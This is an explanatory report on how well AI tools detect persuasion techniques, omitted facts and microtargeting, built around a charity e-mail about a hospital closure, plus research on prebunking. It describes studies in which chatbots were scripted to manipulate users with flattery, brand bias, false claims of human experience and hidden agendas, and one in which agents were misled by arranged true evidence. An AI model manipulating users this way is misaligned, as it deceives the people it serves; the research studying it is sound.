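All of these scores are also for text that resembles the training data. Meguellati and colleagues used a model trained on news to sort sentences from Facebook political adverts into persuasive and neutral. It was right 59% of the time, compared with about 56% for always answering "persuasive". After training on the adverts, it was right 82% of the time. None of the corpora here consists of charity e-mails, so Dana's assistant would have the same problem with the Larkfield appeal.

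### Which techniques are easy and which are hard

Loaded language and name calling are the easiest techniques for software to recognise. In the test by Creanga and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.94 on loaded language and 0.82 on name calling. It scored 0.64 on appeals to fear, 0.29 on the black-and-white fallacy (presenting two options as the only ones), 0.24 on clichés that close down thought, and 0.18 on bandwagon. So software might manage to flag sentence 2 of the Larkfield e-mail, but it is much less likely to flag sentence 4.

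Rarity explains part of this. *Guilt by association* scored zero in both Bulgarian and Polish in the tests that accompany *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages*, which covers parliamentary debates and Russian posts on the messaging app Telegram. The Bulgarian test set contained only two such sentences and the Polish one four, so the Bulgarian score is almost no evidence of how well the detector works.

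Some techniques are also visible in the words themselves. The same project built a very simple program that looked only at strings of three to five characters in a passage that somebody had already marked. It scored 0.60 on loaded language in Bulgarian and 0.68 in Polish, but 0.06 and 0 on straw man. Recognising a straw man requires knowing what the opponent actually said, which short strings of characters don't show.

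The human annotators struggled with similar cases. They found whataboutism and red herrings (both ways of changing the subject) hard to spot in long debates, where a new topic can feel relevant. False equivalence was difficult because the comparison can seem fair to a reader who doesn't know the subject well. An assistant that reads a message one sentence at a time is unlikely to spot any of these.

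Reliance on words also produces typical false alarms. Jose and colleagues went through the flags that their detector raised and found several kinds:

- It flagged insults that an article merely quoted, as when a reporter notes that fans called a goalkeeper "useless".
- It flagged "languishing" as loaded language in a report on sugar prices.
- It flagged phrases such as "our state" as flag-waving (playing on national or group feeling), even in a message of sympathy after an earthquake.
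- It flagged factual reporting about earthquake risk as an appeal to fear.

Each flagged passage resembles the technique on the surface but serves a different purpose in its article. The earthquake example matters most for health and safety messages, where the facts are frightening even when stated carefully. For the doubt technique, the detector mainly flagged questions and only sometimes caught statements.

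Language models also differ in how many techniques they report. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026), a study of chatbots' everyday conversations, found that GPT-5 mini reported techniques more often than expert annotators did and Gemini 2.5 Flash less often. The study ultimately asked for up to three techniques per reply and counted a technique as present if either of two annotators had marked it. Even with this generous scoring, only 58% of the best model's labels on the chatbot replies were right. Two assistants could therefore flag very different numbers of techniques in the same conversation.

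### How far people agree

A detector's F1 score measures how closely it matches human annotations, so its meaning depends on how reliable those annotations are. If a second careful reader would disagree with many of them, a detector that disagrees equally often may be doing as well as a person could.

The 2019 annotators agreed poorly before they discussed their marks. Once a third person had helped to produce a final version, each annotator's agreement with that version ranged from 0.39 to 0.74, on a scale that counts both the passage and the technique. Kmainasi and colleagues report 0.54 for English and 0.55 for Arabic on the same kind of comparison. These figures make the annotators look more reliable than they were, because each one's own marks went into the final version.

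Afroz and colleagues compare people with software more directly. Nine annotators of different ages and political leanings marked Indian news articles. On 46 passages chosen to include ambiguous cases, pairs of annotators had an average overlap score of 0.63, calculated much like an F1 score. Their best model scored 0.41 on a test set that was not deliberately made hard. People clearly did better, though 46 passages is a small sample.

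Results vary most for conversations with chatbots. The DISARM pilot by Smith and colleagues, described earlier, is at the low end, where the two researchers' kappas were only 0.35 to 0.49 and the language model barely beat chance. The chatbot in that study could use 17 tactics to serve five hidden motives, and had instructions never to reveal that it had an agenda.

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) reports much better agreement. Its assistant is a cartoon dog that sits beside a chatbot window and barks at five kinds of manipulation: flattery, favouring a brand, claiming human experiences, slipping in topics the user never raised, and harmful advice. To test it, the researchers scripted the chatbot to use one of the five at fixed points while it helped people plan a trip to Paris or research a presentation. The scripts were crude. For brand bias, the chatbot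 had to describe one hotel warmly over two or three sentences and the other in a single plain sentence. To claim human experience, it had to state a memory outright, such as the smell of bread.

The two lead authors each judged 150 of the chatbot's messages without knowing which ones followed a script. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.78 on whether a message was manipulative and 0.77 on the kind of manipulation. Each confirmed 45 of the 51 scripted manipulations and flagged two of the 99 neutral messages. Harmful advice was easiest to recognise, and both authors confirmed all 12 cases. Slipping in a topic was harder to recognise. One author identified five of the eight cases and the other seven, perhaps because helpful people also raise things nobody asked about.

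Software did better here too. The team tried nine open models on 90 messages each and chose Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, which had an F1 of 0.89. The worst model flagged 54 of the 60 neutral messages. The chosen model made more mistakes during the real experiment. In the 28 messages each person saw, it raised an average of 4.4 false alarms and missed 1.3 of the ten scripted manipulations, which gives an F1 of about 0.75 and a precision of about 66%. A few of those false alarms may have been unplanned manipulation, but the human judges found too little of that in neutral messages to explain most of them. Picking the best of nine models on a small sample also tends to favour a model that scored well partly by chance.

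In the tests on Slavic languages, the same Llama model sorted sentences from debates and Telegram posts into six broad groups of techniques, with a macro F1 between 0.22 and 0.25. The language, categories and kind of text all differ from those in AI Watchdog, so the gap between the results can't be attributed to any one of them. It does show that a model's skill at spotting persuasion in one kind of text may not carry over to another.

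### Weak models, vague categories or real disagreement

A low score could mean that the model is weak, but it could also mean that the category is badly defined or that reasonable readers interpret the sentence differently, and a better model would not fix either of those.

Jose and colleagues' detector and one expert each counted how often six techniques occurred in 200 articles that Meta's Llama 3.1 had written, some as propaganda and some as neutral news. Two more experts each did the same for half of the articles, with no overlap. The table gives the agreement (kappa) between pairs of experts, and between the detector and individual experts.

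| Technique | Expert and expert | Detector and expert |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal to fear | 0.77–0.78 | 0.45–0.52 |
| Loaded language | 0.66–0.77 | 0.70–0.75 |
| Flag-waving | 0.62–0.72 | 0.40–0.49 |
| Name calling | 0.62–0.63 | 0.45–0.52 |
| Exaggeration or minimisation | 0.56 | 0.27–0.60 |
| Doubt | 0.30–0.46 | 0.03–0.37 |

On loaded language, the detector agrees with an expert about as well as another expert does, so there is little room for improvement. On appeals to fear, the experts agree well with each other but the detector doesn't agree well with them, which suggests that the detector is weak and a better model could improve on it. On doubt, the experts agree so little that no model could score well against their labels, and the team dropped the technique from its analysis. The comparison somewhat overstates agreement, both among experts and between the detector and experts, because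 two judges who each count three frightening sentences in an article are treated as agreeing fully even if they chose different sentences.

By the same reasoning, the language model in the DISARM pilot was weak, because it did far worse than the researchers. The researchers also agreed only moderately with each other, so even a model that perfectly imitated one of them would have agreed only moderately with the other.

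The simplest way to tell whether annotators disagree because the categories are vague or because they really see the text differently is to tighten the definitions and measure agreement again. Jose and colleagues did something close to this with 500 news articles, which their annotators sorted into propaganda and non-propaganda. Agreement between pairs of annotators (kappa) rose from about 0.6 to about 0.85 after they discussed their disagreements and labelled the articles again. That suggests they had differed mostly over what the word "propaganda" should cover, although some may also have given way to others during the discussion. Labelling a fresh set of articles afterwards would be a cleaner test.

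Another method is to give annotators the same texts again some weeks later. Annotators who contradict their earlier marks were careless or had an unclear definition to work with. If each annotator is consistent but they still differ from one another, the disagreement is real. Researchers could then check whether it depends on the readers' backgrounds. People who had campaigned to save a hospital might see sentence 2 of the Larkfield e-mail as a fair warning, while council staff might see it as scaremongering. A single "correct" label would then only reflect which group did the marking, and an assistant that learned from it would present that group's view as a fact about the sentence.

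Scripted conversations allow a check that news articles don't, because the researchers know which tactic the chatbot was meant to use. DISARM's chatbot picks a tactic before writing each reply, so Smith and colleagues could compare that tactic with the labels assigned by their two researchers and by the language model. If the researchers' labels mostly matched the chosen tactic and the model's didn't, the text would contain enough evidence to identify the tactic, and the model would be failing to detect it. If neither matched, the tactic may leave no reliable trace in the wording, in which case a better classifier working only from the text couldn't help.

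Some false alarms may be techniques the annotators missed. To find out, a team could mix the software's marks with the human ones, hide where each came from, and ask new judges to accept or reject them. Any false alarms the judges accepted would then count as correct, which would raise the detectors' precision. For a category like doubt, though, the new judges probably wouldn't agree much either.

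## Can an assistant spot what a message leaves out, or that it was aimed at the reader?

The classifiers in the previous section search a message's wording for persuasion techniques, but omission and targeting depend on information outside the message. To detect an omission, an assistant needs information about what a fair account would include, and to confirm targeting, it needs information about how the sender chose the readers.

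Software that judges bias in news often misses bias that comes from what an article leaves out. *MABPD* (2026) presents a system in which several language-model agents debate whether an article is biased. It missed 341 biased articles in a collection of 4,121. The researchers sorted 100 of the misses by hand and attributed 46 to omission, 32 to a one-sided choice of sources and 22 to subtle framing.

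An omission sometimes leaves a trace in the text. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) quotes a conservative German newspaper's report that half of the respondents to a poll thought the public broadcaster ARD's political programmes were balanced and 22% thought they leaned left. Those figures leave 28% unaccounted for, and the newspaper didn't mention that 19% had found ARD conservative. An assistant could notice the gap by adding up the percentages, but it would need the poll itself to find out what was missing. The Larkfield e-mail has no such gap.

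### Finding the missing fact in the Larkfield e-mail

Tang, Wang and Tung (2025), in *The Missing Parts*, define a half-truth as an accurate claim that omits evidence which would significantly change how plausible its implied conclusion is. They built a system that searches for such evidence. On Dana's e-mail, the same method would go like this:

1. *Identify the implied conclusion.* Sentences 1 and 2 suggest that people near Dana will have no emergency department to go to at night.
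2. *Retrieve relevant facts and set aside any that the message already contains.* The council's papers might supply three: the night service would move to a larger hospital four miles away, the drive there takes ten minutes longer, and the Larkfield department opened in 1974.
3. *List what else must be true for the conclusion to hold.* One such assumption is that no other emergency department nearby is open at night.
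4. *Suppose that the assumption is false, and ask whether the conclusion becomes less likely.* It does, so the assistant looks through the retrieved facts for any that bear on the assumption, and finds the larger hospital.

The note can omit the opening date because no assumption depends on it. The ten extra minutes are harder to classify because they support the charity's case. But a note that mentioned the other hospital without the longer drive would also be a half-truth, so a fair note would include both.

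### How well each step works

Language models are good at the first step, stating what a reader would conclude from a message. Yi (2026), in *RCMN*, tested five models on 2,216 messages that fact-checkers had investigated, most of them from politicians or social media. Each model received the message and a short description of its setting, without the fact-checkers' findings. Between 84% and 97% of the models' stated conclusions fully matched the reference answers. A language model drafted those answers before people checked them, so part of this agreement may come from models phrasing things alike.

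The models were much worse at recognising when a message misled by omission. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had an F1 score of 0.46 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had 0.28, although newer models have since replaced both. Claude scored 0.65 on exaggeration, which is often visible in the wording. Both models also tended to find fault with sound messages, scoring 0.39 and 0.18 on the "not misleading" category. That category had only about 60 messages, too few to predict how often an assistant would raise false alarms in an ordinary inbox, where most messages are presumably sound.

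Supplying the missing facts helps a program spot half-truths. Tang and colleagues added a method that does this to an existing fact-checking program and tested it on 2,000 political claims rated by the American fact-checking site PolitiFact. The program found 67% of the half-truths, up from 38%. Its precision stayed at about 55%, so nearly half of the claims it called half-truths had a different PolitiFact rating. The F1 score for half-truths, which combines these two measures, rose from 0.44 to about 0.60.

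These scores also depend on help that Dana's assistant wouldn't have. The evidence came from PolitiFact's articles, with the verdict paragraphs removed, so a journalist had already worked out which facts mattered. Nobody has written a fact-check of the Larkfield appeal. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 PolitiFact claims and concluded that models need evidence selected in this way even when they can reason at length and search the web.

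Li, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Causal Void*, tried to identify omitted facts without a journalist. For each short post or claim, their system retrieves three mainstream news articles from the preceding seven days. A small language model then writes a phrase naming a fact that is in an article but missing from a sentence in the post. A classifier uses these phrases, along with the texts, to decide whether the post is misinformation. The system had a macro F1 of 0.79 on English posts and claims and 0.89 on posts from the Chinese platform Weibo, compared with 0.74 and 0.84 without the retrieved articles.

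So most of the system's accuracy came from the post itself, and the retrieved context added four or five points. The scores also measure only the final verdict. If the system correctly judged a post to be misinformation but named the wrong missing fact, its answer would still be counted as correct. An assistant that made the same mistake would give Dana a false note.

Cherry-picking, or choosing only the evidence that suits a conclusion, has been about as hard to detect. *AIC CTU system at AVeriTeC* (2024) reports near-zero F1 on the "conflicting evidence or cherry-picking" category of a fact-checking competition, where fewer than 7% of the training examples had that label. *Integrating Causal Reasoning into Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) proposes a rule that compares each pair of evidence items under a claim and flags pairs that conflict. This can catch inconsistent evidence, but it would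 miss careful cherry-picking, which leaves out all the conflicting items.

Comparing a story with other coverage can help reveal what it leaves out. Jaradat, Zhang and Li (2024), in *On Context-aware Detection of Cherry-picking in News Reporting*, look for important statements that appear in other outlets' versions of a story but not in the one being checked. Their best model had an F1 of about 0.89 at recognising which statements are important. That score doesn't cover judging whether leaving one out misleads readers.

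Selective evidence can also mislead the assistant that is supposed to expose it. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) arranged true fragments into social media posts that hinted at an unsupported rumour. Twelve of the fourteen models accepted the rumour more than 65% of the time.

### Every text leaves out almost everything

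The Larkfield e-mail also omits the hospital's budget, the number of patients it sees at night and the council's reasons. Even a longer e-mail would leave something out, so an assistant that flagged every omission would flag every message. If it flagged only some omissions, it would be deciding which ones matter, and a reader might not notice that it had made that choice.

The usual test for an omission is whether the missing fact would change what a reader concludes. Tang and colleagues' fourth step is one version of this test. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) applies another to news previews, each a headline with its picture. A model writes down what a reader would understand from the preview and then from the full article. The preview is misleading if the difference substantially shifts how the reader sees the event or its implications. This works well for headlines because the article serves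 as the fair account, but an e-mail has no fuller version to compare it with.

Some evidence suggests that testing for relevance reduces false alarms. When Tang and colleagues removed the step that discards unimportant assumptions, their system raised more false alarms, which lowered macro F1 across true, half-true and false claims from 0.66 to 0.62. F1 for half-truths stayed about the same (0.61 against 0.60).

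The test's result still depends on which conclusion the assistant thinks the e-mail implies. If that conclusion is "there will be no emergency care at night", the larger hospital makes it false, and the omission looks serious. If it is "emergency care will be further away, and some people will die as a result", the larger hospital is consistent with it, and the omission looks minor. Both are reasonable readings of sentences 1 and 2, and Tang and colleagues acknowledge that real claims can be vague or convey several messages at once. An assistant could print the conclusion it tested, so that Dana can reject the note if she never drew that conclusion.

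Flags based on wording favour whichever side sounds calmer, and a relevance test could also partly correct this. The council's notice about consolidating overnight services gets no flag for technique, but it implies that patients will lose nothing and leaves out the extra ten minutes' drive. An assistant that checked for omissions would have something to note about both messages.

The choice of background facts can reintroduce bias. An assistant that learns what matters by comparing outlets will miss anything they all ignore. *NewsLens* (2026) tries to list these gaps by looking for what both progressive and conservative framings of a story leave out. For a set of articles about Kashmir, it consistently listed independent verification of the casualty figures as missing. But because no outlet supplies the missing facts, the lists depend on a language model's judgment of what the coverage should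 contain.

An assistant also goes beyond its evidence if it explains why a fact is missing. The system in *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025) has a language model infer the motive for each omission, such as "to downplay the political motivations behind actions". Inferred motives may help a classifier sort true posts from false ones, but in a note to Dana they would be accusations. The volunteers who wrote the e-mail may not have read the council's plan. "The plan moves the night service four miles away" is safer than "The charity is hiding the new site".

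### What one message reveals about targeting

Sentence 5 of the e-mail mentions that Dana is a school nurse, so the charity has that fact about her. She may have typed it into a membership form, or the charity may have bought a list. Microtargeting means choosing or wording a message for a person based on data about them. The assistant can't tell from the e-mail alone whether the charity did more than insert her job into a standard message. It would need to know who else received the appeal, what their versions contained and how the charity chose the recipients.

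Comparing copies sent to different people could partly show whether a message was aimed at its reader. Suppose a charity sends Dana and her neighbour Omar the same e-mail, except that hers says "As a school nurse, you know" and his says "As a grandfather, you know". An assistant with access to both copies could show that the charity varied the wording, but not which people it had decided not to write to. Pooling copies would also mean collecting a great deal of private mail.

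Some targeted messages contain no personal detail, because the advertiser chooses who sees an advertisement without changing its text. Advertisers may select people by a proxy, such as an interest that stands in for ethnicity. *On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting* (2024) describes research on advertisements that the Internet Research Agency, a Russian influence operation, targeted this way. In a survey, voters whose ethnicity matched the targeted group were less likely than others to notice misinformation in the advertisements or to report them.

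Another approach is to check whether a message matches its reader unusually closely. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, propose using a language model to estimate from an advertisement's text which personality it would appeal to. If the estimate closely matched the user's personality, the software would warn of possible targeting. The software would therefore need a personality profile of its user, the same kind of data that makes microtargeting possible.

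A close match can also be a coincidence. Suppose that one in 20 political advertisements in Dana's feed is targeted at her personality, and that the software warns her about 80% of those and about 30% of the others because they happen to suit her. Out of 1,000 advertisements, it would warn her about 40 that are targeted and 285 that aren't. A warning that somebody had targeted her would therefore be right only one time in eight, even though a warning that the wording closely matches her profile would always be accurate. These numbers are invented, but the problem arises whenever targeting is rare and chance matches are common.

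### Archives, donated advertisements and the EU's notices

Outside records can supply some of what an online advertisement leaves out. Meta and Google keep public archives of political advertisements that list the sponsor, approximate spending and views, and a breakdown of the audience. These archives allow comparisons on a scale no single reader could manage. *A Case for Regulating Political Microtargeting* (Davis, 2025), an undergraduate thesis, used more than 120,000 Meta advertisements from the 2024 US presidential campaign to study how messages varied by age, gender and state.

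An assistant could look up an advertisement in an archive and report, for example, that most of its viewers were women over 55. That wouldn't prove that the sponsor had asked for that audience, because the platform's own software also decides who sees an advertisement. The archives also wouldn't help with the Larkfield e-mail, since they cover only advertisements that somebody paid the platform to show.

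Volunteers can supply a second kind of record by installing a browser extension that copies the advertisements they see. The news organisation ProPublica began collecting Facebook advertisements this way in 2017, and researchers at New York University did so with a tool called Ad Observer. Donated data can reveal political advertisements that a platform failed to label, and the reasons the platform gave each person for seeing an advertisement. But volunteers aren't typical of the public, and the data omits any version of an advertisement that none of them receives. Platforms can also easily obstruct such projects. In 2021 Facebook disabled the New York University researchers' accounts, arguing that their collection broke its privacy rules.

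The European Union instead requires the people behind a political advertisement to disclose its targeting, under Regulation 2024/900, which has applied in full since 10 October 2025. Each advertisement must have a label that identifies it as political, names the sponsor and indicates whether the sponsor used targeting. The label must lead to a longer notice with details such as the amount spent. When an online advertisement is targeted with personal data, the reader must also be able to find out which groups the sponsor aimed at and what kinds of data it used.

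Article 18 of the regulation limits the targeting itself. An advertiser may use only data that came directly from the person, who must have explicitly consented to its use for political advertising. The article bans profiling based on sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, health or political opinions. Newsletters to members and subscribers are exempt unless the sender uses personal data to select the recipients or the messages. A campaign group in the EU that worded its appeals according to each member's job could therefore lose the exemption. The Larkfield e-mail is British, so the regulation doesn't apply to it.

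These notices are the best source for an assistant because they list the targeting criteria, which a reader can't infer. However, an assistant can't easily check whether a notice is accurate. There are also fewer notices than the regulation's drafters probably expected, because Google and Meta stopped accepting political advertisements in the EU in autumn 2025, objecting that the rules were unworkable. Campaigns still publish ordinary posts and send e-mails, many of them without a notice about targeting.

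### Recognising targeting and warning about it

Researchers disagree about how much microtargeting adds to a message's effect. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of experiments, found mixed results for messages that a language model had tailored to the reader. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026) reports a study in which personalised messages changed attitudes no more than one generic message did. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* found a small but consistent advantage for political advertisements matched to personality across four studies. In a simulation based on those results, 2,490 more people in every 100,000 rated an advertisement as persuasive when the match was close than when it was typical.

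People can learn to recognise advertisements that suit their own personality. Lorenz-Spreen, Geers and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting people's ability to detect microtargeted advertising*, showed ten beauty advertisements to British women aged 18 to 40. Five had slogans for extraverts, such as "Love the spotlight", and five for introverts. Participants judged whether each advertisement was aimed at someone with their personality, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

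In the first experiment, with 284 women, one group took an eight-question extraversion test. They then had to spend at least a minute on a screen showing how they ranked against other people. The control group did the same with a test of how readily they take to technology. The group that had learned about its extraversion classified 90% of the advertisements correctly, compared with 64% for the control group.

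A second experiment, with 544 women, separated the parts of this lesson, and nobody received feedback until after the task:

| What participants did first | Advertisements classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Read a description of attitudes to technology | 70% |
| Read a description of extraversion | 72% |
| Read about attitudes to technology and answered questions on their own | 67% |
| Read about extraversion and answered questions on their own | 83% |

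So thinking about one's own position on the trait the advertiser targeted made a clear difference, while just knowing which trait it was made almost none. This is a problem for notices that merely describe how targeting works. The team makes a similar complaint about Facebook's "Why am I seeing this?" button, which gives superficial information and only to people who click it.

However, the women were detecting whether an advertisement matched their personality, which does not show that it was targeted at them. Each woman saw all ten advertisements, and one shown to the whole country will suit about half of its readers. The slogans also made it obvious which personality they addressed, whereas a real advertiser could choose any of dozens of traits. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues did not measure whether women who spotted a match found the advertisement less appealing.

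Carrella and colleagues tested that next step with warnings. They selected British people who scored in the top or bottom 30% on openness to experience, a trait that covers curiosity and imagination. Each participant rated the persuasiveness of the text of 15 real political advertisements from Facebook on a five-point scale. Ten of the advertisements matched the participant's openness, and a pop-up covered five of those ten until the participant closed it. In the later studies, the pop-up began with a warning that the advertisement seemed "written in a style tailored to appeal to you".

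| Study | Participants | Advantage of matching advertisements (points) | Reduction from the warning (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 666 | 0.215 | 0.026 |
| 2a | 432 | 0.149 | 0.033 |
| 2b | 669 | 0.171 | 0.063 |

The warning removed 12%, 22% and 37% of the advantage in the three studies. Only the reduction in Study 2b was statistically significant, and only narrowly (p = 0.046). Carrella and colleagues conclude that the warnings had no meaningful effect, because the plausible range for the reduction stayed below 0.126 points in all three studies, the limit they set for a negligible difference.

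That conclusion is a little too strong. The limit of 0.126 is more than half the targeting advantage in every study, so a warning could remove much of the advantage and its effect would still count as negligible. The range for Study 2b extends to a reduction of 0.115 points, about two-thirds of the advantage. The results rule out a warning that removes the whole advantage, and they make a large effect unlikely.

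The design may also have weakened the warning's effect. In the later two studies, everyone first read an explanation of microtargeting, so the comparison measures only what the pop-up added. Participants also knew that the match came from surveys they had answered, which they may have minded less than covert tracking. The ratings included items such as whether they liked the advertisement, and someone who reads that an advertisement suits their style may agree and like it for that reason. None of the pop-ups told people what other voters had seen instead, so the studies can't show how readers would react to learning that a party had promised their neighbour something different.

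## Does learning about the techniques beforehand protect people?

An assistant could also teach Dana about persuasion techniques before the Larkfield e-mail reaches her. This requires no classifier or search for missing facts, because the lesson's writer can pick an example that certainly contains the technique. But Dana then has to spot the technique herself, perhaps weeks later, and decide what it means for the message in front of her. Psychologists call this kind of advance explanation prebunking, and most of their experiments on it test one form, inoculation.

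### Inoculation theory

The American psychologist William McGuire proposed inoculation theory in 1961. He argued that a weak attack on a belief can prepare a person to resist a strong one, just as a vaccine containing a weakened virus can prompt the body to produce antibodies without making the person ill. He worked with beliefs that hardly anybody questions, such as the value of brushing one's teeth after every meal. People who have never heard an objection to such a belief have never practised answering one, so the belief should be easy to shake.

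According to the theory, inoculation has two parts. One is a sense of threat. The person realises that somebody could talk them out of the belief, and so has a reason to defend it. The other is practice in refuting, which comes from seeing a weak objection along with its answer. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (Komissarov, 2026), a paper on teaching people to use AI, summarises the early research. People who had seen an objection refuted resisted later attacks better than people who had only read more arguments for their belief. The protection also extended to objections the lesson hadn't mentioned.

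For a long time, researchers used inoculation to protect one belief at a time. *Inoculating Against Fake News About COVID-19* describes an experiment on climate change in which participants first learned that some political actors try to mislead people about the subject. They then read facts and arguments against the misleading claims before seeing the misinformation at full strength. This partly protected them, but the researchers had to know in advance what the misinformation would be.

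Researchers have more recently taught people the techniques instead. Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022), in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, give two reasons for the change. Different pieces of misinformation often use the same devices, so one lesson could help against many. Establishing what counts as a fact is also hard, especially in politics, whereas a teacher can explain a false dichotomy without ruling on any disputed claim. The drawback is that people who have learned to resist fear appeals may also resist those that are true.

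### Forewarning

Forewarning only tells people that someone will try to persuade them, without showing them a weakened example. Two common explanations for why this might be enough are that people who know an argument is coming can prepare answers to it, and that people dislike feeling pushed.

In 1994, the consumer researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed a broader account, the persuasion knowledge model. It holds that people learn throughout their lives how advertisers, salespeople and others try to influence them, and draw on that knowledge when they notice an attempt. Once Dana recognises "until midnight tonight" as a tactic, she reads it as information about the charity rather than about a deadline. If the model is right, a short notice could help people who have never studied a list of techniques. Most adults already know a good deal about salesmanship, but they don't always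 realise they are hearing a sales pitch.

### Games and short videos

The best-known inoculation game is Bad News, which takes about 15 minutes in a web browser. The player acts as a producer of fake news, trying to gain followers without losing all credibility, and practises six techniques, including impersonation, emotional language and discrediting opponents. People have played it more than a million times, according to Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*.

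In the first large test, published in 2019, about 14,000 players rated the reliability of the same five posts and headlines before and after the game. Their ratings of the three false items fell noticeably, while their ratings of the two true ones barely moved. The researchers concluded that the game helps people spot misinformation. But the study had no control group, and the players chose to play and to answer the questions.

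Roozenbeek and colleagues ran a more rigorous test of five animated videos, each about 90 seconds long. Each video opens with a warning about misleading content, explains one technique, and illustrates it with a harmless example, such as a clip from *Family Guy*. The researchers randomly assigned Americans to watch one of these or a video about freezer burn. Participants then rated ten made-up social media posts, about half of which used the technique. The researchers measured discernment, the gap between ratings of manipulative posts and ratings of neutral ones.

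The table gives the improvement as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two group averages in standard deviations. A *d* of 0.68 means that a random person who watched the video would score higher than a random person who didn't about 68% of the time. At a *d* of 0.10 it is about 53%, and with no effect it would be 50%.

| Technique in the video | Recognising the technique | Judging which posts are trustworthy | Choosing which posts to share |
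|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional language | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Incoherent arguments | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| False dichotomies | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Scapegoating | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Personal attacks | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

People got clearly better at the skill the video had taught. The effect on trust was about half as large or less, and the effect on sharing was usually smaller still. A sixth experiment retested the emotional-language video a year later and found similar results, bringing the total to 6,464 participants.

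The team then ran the videos on emotional language and false dichotomies as advertisements on YouTube. Nearly a million people watched at least 30 seconds. Within a day, some of them saw a one-question quiz on which technique, if any, a headline used. One headline presented better schools and action on street crime as the only two choices. Across 22,632 answers, viewers of the advertisements recognised the technique about 5% more often than a matched group who hadn't seen them. The effect was just below the minimum that the researchers had decided in advance would matter, but each view cost only about five cents.

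Every headline in the YouTube quiz contained a technique, so viewers who had just become quicker to suspect manipulation would also have scored higher. The laboratory experiments included neutral posts, but a post counted as "trustworthy" if it didn't use the technique, whether or not it was true.

### Better judgement or more suspicion?

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham set out to separate those two effects in the studies of games. They found 41 candidate papers and could reanalyse five, all on Bad News or Go Viral!, a five-minute game about COVID-19 misinformation. In two of the five, the original researchers had collected ratings of true news but left them out of the main analysis or the paper altogether.

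The reanalysis used signal detection theory, a method for studying decisions made on uncertain evidence. In this theory, each news item seems true to a reader to some degree, and readers accept the items above their own cut-off and reject the rest. A lesson can help readers tell true items from false ones, or it can just raise their cut-off, so that they reject more of both. Tom, who rejected true and false claims equally often, has a very high cut-off and no ability to tell the claims apart.

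To measure the ability, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham used a curve that plots the share of true items a person accepts against the share of false items, at every possible cut-off. The area under it is the chance that the person rates a random true item above a random false one, the same quantity that Guo and colleagues computed for their simulated readers. To measure the cut-off, they used an index that runs from −1 for someone who accepts everything, through 0 for no lean, to 1 for someone who rejects everything. These are some of the results:

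| Group | People | Chance of rating true above false, before and after | Lean towards "false", before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad News, 2019 | 13,564 | 88% → 91% | −0.09 → 0.04 |
| Bad News, 2020 | 96 | 73% → 75% | 0.07 → 0.24 |
| Control group, 2020 | 102 | 70% → 71% | 0.03 → 0.07 |
| Go Viral!, 2021 | 151 | 86% → 89% | 0.05 → 0.21 |
| Tetris, 2021 | 235 | 84% → 86% | 0.08 → 0.11 |

(The "after" figures for 2021 combine a test straight after the game with another a week later.)

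Players of Bad News and Go Viral! became more inclined to answer "false", but their ability to tell true items from false ones improved little more than that of people who had played Tetris or nothing. When Modirrousta-Galian and Higham combined all the studies, the games clearly increased the inclination to answer "false" compared with the control groups (*d* = 0.41) but had no significant effect on the ability to tell true from false (*d* = 0.08).

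The main exception was the very large 2019 study, where players got slightly better at ranking the items. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham attribute this to the choice of items, because the true ones were obviously reliable and the false ones were ambiguous. A player who comes away doubting anything that seems uncertain will mark down an ambiguous false headline but not an obviously true one, so her score will rise even though she hasn't learned to tell truth from falsehood.

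They argue that this general doubt could do more harm than the misinformation. Someone who wrongly believes that 5G masts cause COVID-19 may damage a mast, but someone who wrongly rejects the evidence for vaccines may go unvaccinated.

The finding about the lean is convincing, but the evidence that the games don't improve ability is weaker. Based on the published figures, the extra improvement could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.4, and 0.4 would be well worth having. Several of the groups had fewer than 100 people.

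### The replies

Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, answered with the same kind of analysis on far more data. They pooled the results of 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and videos made people better at telling reliable news from unreliable news, without making them more suspicious overall.

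The psychologist Tom Stafford, who reviewed the dispute in the newsletter piece *Helping people spot misinformation*, thinks the new analysis is rigorous but sees one reason for doubt, which is that all 33 experiments came from one extended research group. If they shared a flaw, such as false items with unrealistically clear signs of being false, adding more like them wouldn't remove it. Stafford also cites an independent 2024 study by Hoes and colleagues, who collected their own data and found that people became more sceptical but no better at telling true items from false ones.

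An earlier meta-analysis doesn't settle the matter either. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* covered 42 studies and found that inoculation even raised belief in true information, but Loughnan, van Stekelenburg and colleagues (2025) later challenged its methods in *Concerns Regarding the Methodology of a Psychological Inoculation Meta-Analysis on Misinformation*.

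The most informative experiments come from a team that included both supporters and critics of inoculation. *Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone* (Pennycook, Berinsky and colleagues, 2024) reports five studies with 7,286 people. The test headlines were based on real true and false news, and the researchers varied whether each one used emotional manipulation. Across the studies, the video about emotional manipulation again helped participants recognise it, but did not improve their ability to tell true headlines from false ones.

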